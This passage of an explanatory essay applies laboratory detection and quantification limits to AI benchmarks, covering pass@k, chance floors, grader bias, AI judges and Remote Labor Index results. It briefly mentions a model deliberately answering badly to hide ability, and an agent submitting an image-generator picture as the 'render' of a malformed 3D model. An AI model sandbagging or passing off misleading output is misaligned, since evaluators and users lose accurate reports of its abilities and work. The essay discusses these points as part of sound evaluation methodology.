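Pass@k is much easier to defend when the checker is sound. Chen, Tworek and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of someone who makes k attempts and has an oracle to pick the best. Programmers often have something close to an oracle, because they can run each program and keep one that works. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the checks were used to pick from 100 attempts. It solved 44.5% when the pick was based on the model's own confidence. Much of the gain from repeated attempts therefore depends on being able to tell which attempts succeeded.

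An attacker may also be able to tell which attempt worked, since a successful break-in is usually obvious. If a model finds a way into a certain kind of system on 1% of attempts, pass@1 makes the threat look small, but 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts raise the floor in the same way when a grader is faulty, but here the checker is sound, so the 63% is a real risk.

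How well pass@k reflects the danger depends on the consequences of failed attempts and on whether the attacker can recognize a success. An attacker can try an exploit repeatedly on a private copy of the software, but failed attempts on a live system may set off an alarm. Without a laboratory, someone who asks for a chemical recipe may be unable to tell which of 100 answers is correct. In such cases, k should be the number of attempts that a realistic attacker could make and check.

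Repeated attempts make a score of zero more informative for testers who want to rule out a dangerous ability. By the rule of three, 100 failures in 100 attempts at a task rule out success rates above 3%, but only for the settings used in the test. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 in one of their models, while 0.8 was best for pass@100. More varied attempts are more likely to include a success. A tester who draws 100 nearly identical attempts may therefore miss an ability that an attacker could find by changing one setting.

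### Requiring every attempt to succeed

The opposite rule counts an item as solved only if all k attempts succeed, which lowers a guesser's floor to c^k. For four options and ten attempts, that is about one in a million. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) gives one in ten million for five options.

Requiring every attempt to succeed suits an agent that handles refunds, where every failure affects a customer, but it is a poor way to look for a weak ability. A system that solves each item 80% of the time scores only 11% when all ten attempts must succeed, so a system with a low score may still have a lot of ability.

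Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure between the two extremes. *Cover@τ* is the share of items that a system solves on at least a proportion τ of its attempts. Setting τ well above the chance rate excludes random guessers without requiring success on every attempt. The table compares the measures, using long-run success rates for Cover@0.4. The first two systems come from an example by Dragoi and colleagues.

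| System, on four-option items | One attempt | Any of 10 | All of 10 | Cover@0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every item half the time | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Always solves half the items and never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses uniformly | 25% | 94% | 0.0001% | 0% |
| Always picks option B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

None of the measures removes the last blank's score, because it gets the same questions right by luck on every attempt. Shuffling the options between attempts would turn it into a random guesser, which the stricter measures can exclude.

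Dragoi and colleagues also proved that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights of k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). As k grows, more of the weight falls on values of τ near zero. At k = 256, the weighted average of τ is 0.4%, so pass@256 mainly measures whether a system solves an item at all.

Raising the success rate required to count a problem as solved can greatly change how two models compare. On five mathematics tasks that differed from the training problems, the base model solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time, and the best trained model solved 33.6%. When the threshold was four fifths, the figures were 1.1% and 23.3%. Training had clearly made the model far more reliable, whatever its effect on which problems the model could solve at all.

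### What a pass@k report needs

A pass@k score is hard to interpret without k, the false-pass rate, the number of attempts drawn per item and the score of a blank at the same k. Reports should also give the sampling temperature, since it affects how varied the attempts are.

*Riemann-Bench* (2026), a test of very hard mathematics, sets a good example by reporting that it ran every model 100 times on each problem and used the estimator from the Codex paper, so readers know how much data lies behind each score. The estimator also needs genuine attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a code security paper with the same main title as the one by Dragoi and colleagues, criticises testers who count checks on a single program as separate attempts.

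To estimate the false-pass rate, a tester can read a sample of the successful attempts, starting with items that the system solved only once or twice. Those items are the most likely to have been solved by luck, and they can make up much of the score when k is large.

For tests with numerical answers, the tester can also get a blank from the attempts already drawn, by grading each problem's attempts against the answer to a different problem, chosen at random. If the 256 attempts at one problem include the answer to the other in 15% of these pairings, the numbers the model tends to give would alone score about 15% at pass@256. This blank misses guesses that use the question, such as a number of roughly the right size. Having the model answer without reasoning, as Yue and colleagues did, captures those guesses, but the tester has to allow it the same 256 attempts.

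## When a detected score can be used as a quantity

A score above the LoB of a blank that had the same number of attempts shows that a system can do something the blank can't. But people usually want to compare scores with each other, by saying that one model is twice as good as another, that a score is up three points or that one system ranks above another. A score can be clearly above the blank's and still be far too imprecise for these comparisons.

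*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and data analyses. The score is the share of projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as what a human professional delivered. GPT-5 succeeded on four projects (1.7%) with a harness that works through text commands and two (0.8%) with one that operates a graphical desktop. If the harnesses were equally good, six successes would split at least that unevenly 69% of the time, so the twofold difference in scores is weak evidence that the first harness is better.

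### From a precision goal to an LoQ

The LoQ depends on a goal for imprecision and a goal for bias. The goal for imprecision is easiest to work out for independent items with one attempt each and a floor of zero. A system with a true rate of p then scores p on average, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n) on n items. Dividing the second by the first gives the CV:

CV = √((1 − p)/(n × p))

If the CV may be no larger than v, solving for p gives:

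LoQ = 1/(1 + n × v²)

For 30 items and a CV of 20%, this is 1/(1 + 30 × 0.04), or 45%. For a test with many items, the formula requires about 1/v² successes, which is 25 for a CV of 20% and 100 for a CV of 10%, the same count that Currie's detector needed with no background.

On four-option items, the goal has to apply to the chance-corrected score, which doubles from 6.7% to 13.3% when the raw score rises from 30% to 35%. Suppose a system knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its true rate is p = (1 + 3k)/4, and its corrected score averages k, with a standard deviation of (4/3) × √(p(1 − p)/n). Requiring a CV of at most v then gives:

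(1 − k)(1 + 3k) ≤ 3 × n × v² × k²

The smallest k that satisfies this is the LoQ on the corrected scale:

LoQ = (1 + √(1 + 3A))/(3A), where A = 1 + n × v²

| Items | Floor 0%, CV 20% | Floor 0%, CV 10% | Four options, corrected, CV 20% | Four options, corrected, CV 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 77% | 57% | 82% |
| 120 | 17% | 45% | 30% | 57% |
| 198 | 11% | 34% | 23% | 46% |
| 500 | 4.8% | 17% | 14% | 30% |
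| 2,500 | 1.0% | 3.8% | 6.1% | 13% |

With 198 four-option items, a system has to know 23% of the answers, which corresponds to a raw score of 43%, before the CV of its corrected score falls to 20%.

The gap between detecting an ability and measuring it is widest when the floor is zero. On 120 items with a floor of zero, the LoD is 2.5% and the LoQ for a CV of 20% is 17%, seven times as high. On 198 four-option items, a system must know about 15% of the answers to reach the LoD, because guessing makes smaller amounts of ability hard to detect. The LoQ is therefore only one and a half times as high.

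If the items come in groups, n should be the equivalent number of independent items. In Qiu's example of 100 mathematics problems from ten templates, that number is about 13, which raises the LoQ for a CV of 20% from 20% to 66%.

### Choosing the goal

The 20% goal is a convention from thyroid testing, where it defines functional sensitivity, and nothing about benchmarks makes it the right goal for them. A tester has to choose a goal based on the claim that the score will support.

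For "twice as good", both scores need a small CV. If two independent scores have the same CV, v, the 95% range for their ratio runs from the observed ratio divided by e^(2.77v) to the observed ratio multiplied by it. For an observed ratio of 2, this gives:

| CV of each score | 95% range for the true ratio |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.7 to 6.1 |
| 20% | 1.1 to 3.5 |
| 10% | 1.5 to 2.6 |
| 5% | 1.7 to 2.3 |

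A CV of 20% is barely enough for the tester to say that one system is better than the other. To say that it is twice as good, rather than one and a half times or three times as good, the tester needs a CV closer to 5%.

A three-point difference between scores takes fewer items to measure near 5% than near 50%, because low scores vary less in absolute terms. For two independent scores near 50%, the 95% margin on the difference falls to 3 points only with about 2,100 items. Near 5%, about 400 are enough. Ratios follow the opposite pattern, so a low score can be precise to within a point or two and still be useless for saying how many times better one system is than another.

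To rank one system above another, a tester needs only the direction of the difference. Running both systems on the same items helps, because the tester can then compare them on the items that only one of them solves. Suppose two systems score 43% and 41% on 500 items. If the scores came from separate sets of items, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points. But if both systems ran on the same items and disagreed on only 20, with the first solving 15 of those, equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven only 4% of the time.

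Near the top of the scale, the failure rate may be the quantity of interest. If an agent succeeds on 235 of 240 refund requests, its score has a CV of only 1%, but its failure rate is based on five cases and has a CV of 44%. A firm therefore couldn't safely conclude that this agent makes half as many mistakes as one with ten failures.

### The Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3%

Manus, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Mazeika and colleagues write that they used 230 private projects for scoring, but the published percentages match whole numbers of successes only if the total is 240.

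An agent that delivers nothing scores zero, so if the graders make no mistakes, a single success counts as a detection. Manus's six successes would still count if the graders wrongly passed up to about 1.1% of failed projects. But its 2.5% score is an imprecise measurement, with a CV of about 40%. The LoQ for a CV of 20% on 240 projects is 9.4%, or about 23 successes. The Wilson interval for Manus's true rate runs from 1.2% to 5.3%, and even at the top of that range the CV would be 27%.

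Scores have since risen well above the LoQ. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that developed the index with the data company Scale AI, published several of the intermediate scores in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic announced the model on 9 November 2026 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

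| Agent | Score | Projects, out of 240 | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 40% |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 31% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 21% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 15% |
| Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | 14% |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 8% |

The score grew by a factor of 16.5 from Manus to Fable 5.2. If we treat the two results as independent, the 95% range for that factor is 7 to 37, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from Manus's score. The gain in percentage points is much better measured, at 39 points with a margin of 6.5. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 both scored above the LoQ, and the growth factor between them is also fairly well measured, at 2.3 with a range of 1.7 to 3.1.

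These ranges cover only chance variation, but the way the agents were run also changed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a budget of up to $30 per project for the early agents. For its later tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. It also added a second agent that criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the money ran out. The growth factor therefore reflects changes in budgets and harnesses as well as in the models.

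Missing results can also shift a score. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, when its first score was 16.1%. With the 22 missing projects included, the score would have been between 14.6%, if all of them had failed, and 23.8%, if all had succeeded.

Rankings on the index need the same caution. Scale Labs states that "There is no confidence interval for Automation Rate", and the twelve entries below third place have between two and ten successes each. Anthropic's table gives 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference of one project. Other leaderboards include margins of error, which make uncertain rankings easier to spot. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the top two agents for professional tasks score 75.5% ± 4.7 and 73.5% ± 4.9, so the two-point lead could easily be luck.

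Counting money earned instead of projects completed doesn't help, because a few expensive projects can dominate the total. Grok 4 completed five projects and GPT-5 with the desktop harness completed two, but each system earned $858 in total.

Mazeika and colleagues got a finer ranking by showing graders the work of two agents side by side and asking which was closer to acceptable. They turned the answers into Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. This method also uses the failed projects, so it can separate agents that rarely succeed. ChatGPT agent was fifth by score but third by Elo. GPT-5's two harnesses, which had seemed to differ by a factor of two, were 5 points apart, so the better one would win about 51% of comparisons. But Elo ratings can't support a claim of "twice as good" either, because only the differences between them are meaningful.

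### Bias that more items leave in place

More items make a score settle down, but it may settle on the wrong value. Suppose a grader wrongly fails a share f of the real successes and wrongly passes a share g of the failures. The average score of a system with a true rate of p is then:

average score = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × g

Suppose f is 5% and g is 1%. A system with a true rate of 2% will score 2.9% on average, or 44% too high. One with a true rate of 50% will average 48%, or 4% too low. The same grader therefore overestimates weak systems and slightly underestimates strong ones, and using ten times as many items would not change these averages.

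The bias therefore sets its own LoQ. If the score may be too high by at most a share b of the true rate, the true rate has to be at least:

g/(b + f + g)

With the 15% goal that Haynesworth and colleagues used for antibody tests, this comes to 4.8%. The imprecision goal alone would have allowed an LoQ of 1% on 2,500 items, but the grader's false passes make any score below 4.8% too biased.

A tester who knows f and g can correct for them, much as one subtracts the chance rate. But estimating g well requires checking many failures. If a tester finds that the grader passed one of 100 failures, g could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.4%, a wide range to subtract from a score of 3%.

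Faults in a benchmark can distort the difference between two scores or their ratio. If 10% of items are unsolvable, or have wrong answer keys that no able system will match, true rates of 20% and 40% become scores of 18% and 36%. The second score is still twice the first, but the difference has shrunk from 20 points to 18. False passes mainly distort the ratio. With a g of 1%, true rates of 2% and 4% become scores of about 3% and 5%, so the difference is nearly unchanged but the second score is no longer twice the first.

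Human graders can make these errors too. On the Remote Labor Index, three people judged each piece of work and the majority decided. Two graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly everything fails. Two graders who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94.2% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every piece of work marked as a success, which is a better safeguard. The audit removes false passes, which matter most near the floor, but it can't recover good work that the graders rejected.

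### AI judges that favour some systems

An AI judge's errors often depend on which system's work it is grading, so they may change the ranking as well as the scores. Errors that are the same for every system may leave the ranking intact.

The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index, an agent that opens both pieces of work in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set its strictness so that it matched the human graders' 3.3% for four earlier agents. They then applied it to two new models:

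| Model | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge's scores were 2.9 and 2.3 times too high. The judge still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so its scores could be useful for comparing agents but not for stating how much work an agent can do. A judge calibrated on weaker agents may also not suit stronger ones. In one failure, GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and then supplied an attractive picture from an image generator as its "render". A judge has to open the 3D file to notice, and the Center for AI Safety points out that today's agents are weakest at operating such software.

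Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much of this error remains however many items a test has. The study collected 350,000 judgments in which nine AI judges rated the answers of several dozen systems from 0 to 5. It split the variation in the ratings into parts due to systems, items, judges and their combinations. The variance of the error in a system's score, relative to other systems, is:

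error variance = SI/I + SJ/J + SIJ/(I × J) + E/(I × J × R)

Here I is the number of items, J the number of judges and R the number of times each judge rates each answer. SI is the variance from systems doing unusually well on certain items, and SJ is the variance from judges favouring certain systems. SIJ is the variance from particular combinations of system, item and judge, and E is the remaining randomness. Adding items shrinks every term except SJ/J, which only more judges can reduce.

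With 30 items and one judge, the smallest detectable difference between two systems ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points across four sets of items. Even with infinitely many items, it would be 0.40 to 1.09 points. The median of 60 improvements Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points. A second judge would lower the smallest limit for infinitely many items from 0.40 to 0.28 points.

These limits depend on which judges are in the panel. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. When the analysis was restricted to the six current judges, three of the four sets could reach a reliability of 0.8 with a single judge, given enough items, whereas none could when all nine were included. The SJ term also counts as error only if the tester wants a verdict that other judges would share. Someone who only wants to know how one judge rates two systems can ignore it.

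The judges' tendency to favour certain systems almost disappeared when they compared two answers instead of rating each one. Comparison introduced a different bias, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Showing each pair in both orders can correct for this.

Anand also found an equivalent of the dead sensor. At first, the service that ran the judges answered 99.8% of repeated requests with a stored copy of the earlier response. This made the judges seem perfectly consistent, and a tester who didn't check would have estimated the random error as zero.

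### Zhu and Zhang's audit of AI judges

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) tested an AI judge the way a laboratory tests an instrument, citing Currie's work on detection limits. They wanted to know whether a model can predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be correct. They set consistency targets for the judge in advance, and two successive versions of the experiment missed these targets before the researchers could study the main question.

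In the first version, one model wrote four step-by-step solutions to each arithmetic task. A second model, the judge, saw a quarter, half, three quarters or all of a solution and answered A or B to indicate whether it was right or wrong. The researchers recorded the probability the judge gave to each letter. In an earlier trial, swapping the meanings of A and B had tended to reverse the ranking of the solutions, so they asked every question both ways and averaged the results.

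When some of the measurements were repeated, the probabilities barely changed, with a median change of 0.0067, well within the goal of 0.03. But the ranking of the four solutions changed a great deal. The median rank correlation between the first and second measurements was 0.40, well below the goal of 0.90.

Both results were correct because the solutions were almost tied. In a typical group, the smallest gap between neighbouring solutions was 0.0000000003, about 20 million times smaller than the judge's noise. In 12 of the 32 groups, at least two solutions had exactly the same probability. The tasks caused these ties and near-ties. Overall, 78% of the solutions were right, and only 16% of tasks had both right and wrong solutions, so the other tasks had no difference in correctness to rank.

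Zhu and Zhang used a simulation to test whether averaging repeated answers from the judge would help, treating the recorded probabilities as the true ones. They ran 500 trials at each of seven sample sizes, from 8 to 500 samples per measurement, and no trial met the goal. The largest sample size would have required 748,000 calls to the judge, and it raised the median correlation only to 0.57. For a probability near 50%, it would take about 3 billion billion samples to reduce the sampling error to the size of the typical smallest gap, and no number of samples could rank an exact tie.

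In the second version, the judge ranked ten solutions at once. The researchers sent 100 requests and repeated them byte for byte a day later. Only 78 of the rankings were the same, against a goal of 99. The judge's first choice was the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order, so someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could have reported that the judge was almost perfectly stable.

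Waiting a day made almost no difference in a follow-up, where rankings from the same day agreed 80.5% of the time and rankings from different days 80.0%. Across models from four providers, repeated rankings by the same model agreed between 74% and 88% of the time. One likely cause of the disagreement is that providers process many users' requests together, which can slightly alter the calculations. On the researchers' own server, with software meant to prevent this, agreement was 98.7% when the server was quiet and 89% when it was busy.

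Averaging can reduce this kind of noise. Zhu and Zhang estimate by simulation that two rankings, each combined from five, would agree 98% of the time. The combined ranking would be more repeatable, but any bias that all five share would remain.

The near-ties came from the researchers' own tasks, and they acknowledge that a judge might do better when comparing clearly different answers. But others could easily repeat their mistake of setting goals before measuring the noise and the gaps. The researchers calculate that a pilot with about 2% of the calls would have shown that neither goal could be met.

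Both the noise and the gaps came from the judge, so Zhu and Zhang also ran a test with errors of known size. They wrote sets of ten solutions, one correct and nine with a deliberate error, and had the judge rank each of 85 sets four times. A judge ranking at random would put the correct solution above a given wrong one half the time.

| Size of the error, relative to the right answer | Right solution ranked higher |
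|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 76% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 79% |
| 1% to 10% | 81% |
| 10% to 100% | 99% |
| 100% or more | 90% |

The judge chose the right solution more often than chance at every error size, but met the 95% standard for an LoD only for errors of 10% to 100%. Among errors of the same kind, larger ones were no easier to spot for four of the five kinds. For the largest off-by-one errors, the judge chose the right solution only 33% of the time, although that figure rests on nine comparisons, each run four times. Larger errors seem easier to spot in the table because different kinds of slip tended to produce errors of different sizes. The judge was responding to the kind of slip, not its size, so its rankings have no LoQ for the size of an error. Extra calls would only make the same response more precise.

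## Whether ability is enough like a substance for the limits to apply

The LoD of a blood test is an amount of a substance, and a patient's sample contains a definite amount of that substance whether or not anyone measures it. Programming ability may not come in amounts like that. A tester could still calculate an LoD for a programming benchmark, but it would be unclear what the number describes.

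### Benchmarks as instruments

The case for applying laboratory limits to AI benchmarks starts from metrology, the science of measurement. A metre stick is too coarse to compare the thickness of two sheets of paper, and a benchmark can be too coarse to compare two AI systems. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) complained in *Metrology for AI* that researchers routinely compared systems without checking for this. They wanted every benchmark to state its precision (how much repeated measurements vary) and its resolution (the smallest change it can detect).

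Welty and colleagues used the example of WS353, which tests how well a system judges the similarity of two words. Its reference values are the average ratings that 13 to 16 people gave to 353 word pairs, on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings of a typical pair had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. To find the resolution, they showed new raters two pairs at a time and asked which pair was more similar. The answers matched the original ratings 95% of the time only if the pairs were at least 1.8 points apart, and 46% of the gaps between pairs are smaller than that.

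Four published systems had scored between 0.74 and 0.84 on WS353. When Welty and colleagues scored the systems against one rater at a time, the scores varied more between raters than between systems, and no two systems differed significantly. Their statistical test may have missed real differences, because it didn't account for all four systems being scored against the same raters. The systems also kept their order when the researchers collected new ratings. But some of the reference values had drifted, and the average rating for the pair "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19.

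Metrology doesn't require anyone to know the true value of what they measure. Welty and colleagues point out that metrologists regard true values as unknowable, and can calibrate instruments against one another when there is no reference. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that laboratory instruments drift and respond to interfering substances, and recommends including detection and quantification limits in every record of a measurement. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) compares a benchmark result without reliability figures to a clinical measurement without validity data. Keller, Steed and Bergman, of NIST's centre for AI standards, write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many AI evaluations don't state precisely what they measured.

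Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, called for a separate discipline of "model metrology", in which specialists would build benchmarks, just as specialists took over building microscopes from scientists once the work became complex enough. They consider general abilities such as reasoning too poorly defined to measure, and prefer narrow tests with explicit rules and freshly generated cases. A Canadian court held Air Canada liable after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that didn't exist. An airline could, for example, test how often its chatbot makes such promises. The result is a failure rate, and the laboratory limits suit it well. They are much harder to apply to a score that is supposed to represent something broader.

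### A zero and a unit

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) objects that benchmarks, unlike rulers, measure abstract concepts for which no definite metric exists. A concentration of zero means none of the substance is present, and a milligram per litre is the same amount in every laboratory. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, sorts AI measurements by the kind of scale they use. A leaderboard only ranks systems. Differences between ability estimates from item response theory are meaningful, but the zero is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius. Perrier's examples of AI quantities with a true zero are training time, energy use and the number of parameters. A single scale of capability may not exist, because one system can beat another at some tasks and lose at others.

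The usual goal for an LoQ, a CV of 20%, is meaningless on a scale with an arbitrary zero. A thermometer that reads 20°C with a standard deviation of 1 degree has a CV of 5%. In kelvin the same reading is 293, and the CV is 0.3%, although the thermometer is no more precise. An ability scale has the same problem if someone chose its zero for convenience.

A success rate has a true zero, and 10% is twice 5%, but the rate is a share of the items on a particular test. A system that solves 5% of olympiad problems may solve 90% of school problems, so its "amount" of mathematical ability depends on the test.

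Defenders can reply that people had to construct physical scales too. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) mentions the metre, which was originally defined as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) proposes a scale for AI ability that starts at zero and is measured in bits. The test asks a system to continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", which lists Mediterranean countries clockwise. An item's difficulty is the least information a hint must contain for a small reference language model to continue the sequence, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the model uses. A system's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

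Difficulty predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.79 across 51 items and 12 systems. If the scale has a true zero, replacing the reference model should be like switching from metres to feet, with new numbers but the same ratios between systems. The published curves for three reference models allow a rough check:

| Reference model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Sol ÷ Haiku | Sol ÷ Qwen |
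|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 239 bits | 121 bits | 27 bits | 2.0 | 9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 160 bits | 87 bits | 9.5 bits | 1.8 | 17 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 152 bits | 78 bits | 8 bits | 1.9 | 19 |

The ratio between the two stronger systems hardly changes, which is good evidence for the scale, although the value of 239 is an extrapolation beyond the hardest item. The ratio to the tiny Qwen2.5-1.5B varies by a factor of two. The easiest items have a difficulty of 7 or 8 bits, which is too hard for weaker systems. Hernández-Orallo also adds artificial successes at zero difficulty to anchor each curve. The scale therefore has the least support near zero, where a tester would need it to establish an LoD.

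### Two systems that score 5%

Every drop of a well-mixed solution has the same composition, but benchmark items differ in kind. Imagine two systems that both average 5% on 120 items with a floor of zero. An erratic system has a 5% chance of solving each item on every attempt. A specialist always solves the same six items and never solves the others. If both solve six items in one run, their scores are identical. Repeating the run on the same items separates them:

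| Result | Erratic system | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Items solved in one run | 6 on average, usually 2 to 11 | 6 |
| Items solved in both of two runs | 0.3 on average | 6 |
| Items solved at least once in ten runs | 48 on average | 6 |
| Items solved at least once in 60 runs | 114 on average | 6 |

Two runs are usually enough. If the erratic system solves six items in the first run, it has a 74% chance of solving none of them in the second and a one in 64 million chance of solving all six again.

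Using new items in each run wouldn't help. In a random new set, the number of items that suit the specialist varies by chance, and its score has the same distribution as the erratic system's. An LoD stated as an expected score therefore doesn't distinguish between the two systems.

The two systems have very different prospects on new items. The erratic system has a weak general ability, and someone who can check its answers could get it to solve 95% of new items by making 60 attempts at each. The specialist's prospects depend on what its six items have in common. If they are all programming tasks with a one-line fix, it will probably solve other tasks of that kind and nothing else. If it solved them only because it had seen the answers in training, it will solve no new items.

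After one run with six successes, the 95% interval for either system's expected score on new items is 2.3–10.5%. Ten runs with 60 successes in total narrow the erratic system's interval to 3.9–6.4%, assuming new items are equally hard for it, but leave the specialist's unchanged.

Real systems fall between these extremes. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. They calculated the share of the variation in results that came from lasting differences between problems, which would be 0 for the erratic system and 1 for the specialist. The median was 0.74, so the models were more like the specialist. If a model scoring 5% had the same value, it would repeat about three quarters of its correct answers on the next run. The models ran at a low temperature, and raising it would probably make them more erratic. Zhou,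 Wen and colleagues found that two or three runs are enough for a useful estimate.

Some studies instead report the share of items with the same result in every run. That share was 79.7% for Zhou, Wen and colleagues, and 82.5% on *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of particle physics software, which also used five runs. This figure is misleading when scores are very low. The erratic system fails 77% of items in all five runs because it fails nearly everything. A tester should therefore look at how often it solves the same items again.

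The same contrast appears at higher scores. GPT-5.1 took the 200 questions of *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a chemistry simulation benchmark, four times. It was always right on 42, always wrong on 40 and inconsistent on 118. NIST compared two reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on each table question, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to another. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar items. Under that definition, a tester would report that the specialist scores 100% on one kind of item and 0% on the rest.

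### Substitutes for a weak sample

Under EP17, a laboratory must establish an LoD using samples with a low, known amount of the substance, which it can prepare by dilution. A tester cannot dilute a model to a known fraction of its ability, so they need a substitute for such samples.

A smaller model is the easiest to find and can be tested in the normal way, but it is hard to know how much ability it has. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a method that places new models by comparing them with reference models. These resemble laboratory calibrators, but a laboratory can trace its calibrators to a recognised standard, whereas a reference model's capability is itself an estimate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that few safety benchmarks attempt traceable calibration.

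Early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved early in training, usefully share the final model's design. But if an ability appears abruptly, as it did in some of the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained, there may be no checkpoint with just a little of it. An early checkpoint may also fail because it hasn't yet learned the answer format.

A tester could also damage a capable model, for instance by storing its numbers with fewer bits (quantization). *Saying, Not Knowing* (Dutta et al., 2026) found that heavily quantized small models could still write rare words that they could no longer define. Unlike dilution, which reduces everything in a sample by the same proportion, this damage removed some abilities before others.

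In *Enhancing LLM Evaluations*, Bradley (2025) degraded the questions instead of the model. In 10,000 three-option questions about short passages, Bradley replaced each character of the passage with a random one with probability p. At a rate of 30%, a five-letter word has a 17% chance of surviving intact. Plotting a model's score against p gives a curve from its score on the ordinary test to its score when the passages are meaningless. Bradley intended this "garbling" to separate strong models whose ordinary scores had bunched near the top, and it did so best at rates of 30% to 40%.

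The curve resembles a dilution series because the signal weakens in controlled steps, ending with something like a blank. But the blank was hard to interpret. In early trials, the best model scored about 65% with fully garbled passages, instead of the 33% expected from guessing, because models can answer some questions from general knowledge or by ruling out options. Bradley then kept only the 1,027 questions that two models had got wrong without the passage. On these, most models scored well below 33% once 60% of the characters were garbled. The selection had favoured questions with tempting wrong answers, much as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam did.

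Garbling a test is only partly like diluting a sample, because it makes the task harder and leaves the model's ability unchanged. The model has to reconstruct the text as well as answer the question. Diluting a sample by half halves its concentration for every analyser, but the effect of garbling half the characters varies between models. Some small models matched larger ones on intact passages but fell behind as garbling increased. A strong model's low score on a garbled test therefore shows how it handles nearly unreadable questions, which may be very different from how a weak model handles clear ones.

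Mixing answers would be closer to dilution. A tester could take the answers to a random 5% of items from a model that solves them all, and the rest from a blank that solves none. The expected score would be exactly 5%, and doubling the model's share would double it. The tester could use this mixture to test the grader and confirm the arithmetic behind the LoD. But the mixture would behave like the erratic system if the tester chose new items for the capable model on every run, and like the specialist if the items stayed the same. To choose between them, the tester would already have to know how weak systems behave, which the sample was supposed to show.

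### Recalled answers and hidden ability

A model may score well on a benchmark because it saw the answers during training. Saxon and colleagues observe that an answer key would get 100% on an exam, just as a scholar would. According to PYMNTS, NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that reduces the risk of leaked answers by testing models on data their developers can't access.

The greater danger in relying on a low score is that the system may have performed below its ability, by using the wrong format, refusing to answer or deliberately answering badly. Three Claude models refused so many of Hernández-Orallo's sequence questions that the study used versions with a fallback. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes *latent* capabilities, which a better prompt or an adjustment inside the model can bring out, from *absent* ones, which require training. A model can score zero whether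 the capability is latent or absent.

A blood test can also read too low if something in the blood suppresses the signal. A laboratory can check for this by adding a known amount of the substance being measured to the patient's sample and seeing whether the reading rises as expected. AI testers can't run this check on a model because they can't add a known amount of ability to it.

Hidden ability can greatly weaken a negative result. A blank has a 95% chance of scoring at or below the LoB, and a system exactly at the LoD has a 5% chance, so the blank is 19 times as likely to produce such a score. If the system also has a one in five chance of failing to show its ability for the whole run, the 5% rises to 20% + 80% × 5%, or 24%, and the blank is only about four times as likely to produce the low score. The test also no longer has an LoD, however many items it contains, because it can't detect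 even a perfect system more than 80% of the time.

### A score as an inference

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, take a middle position. They think benchmarks can support estimates of ability, but only by inference. Anyone who treats a score as evidence of ability already assumes a theory of what the ability is and how it affects test results. Jo and Wilson want testers to state that theory first and derive their methods from it.

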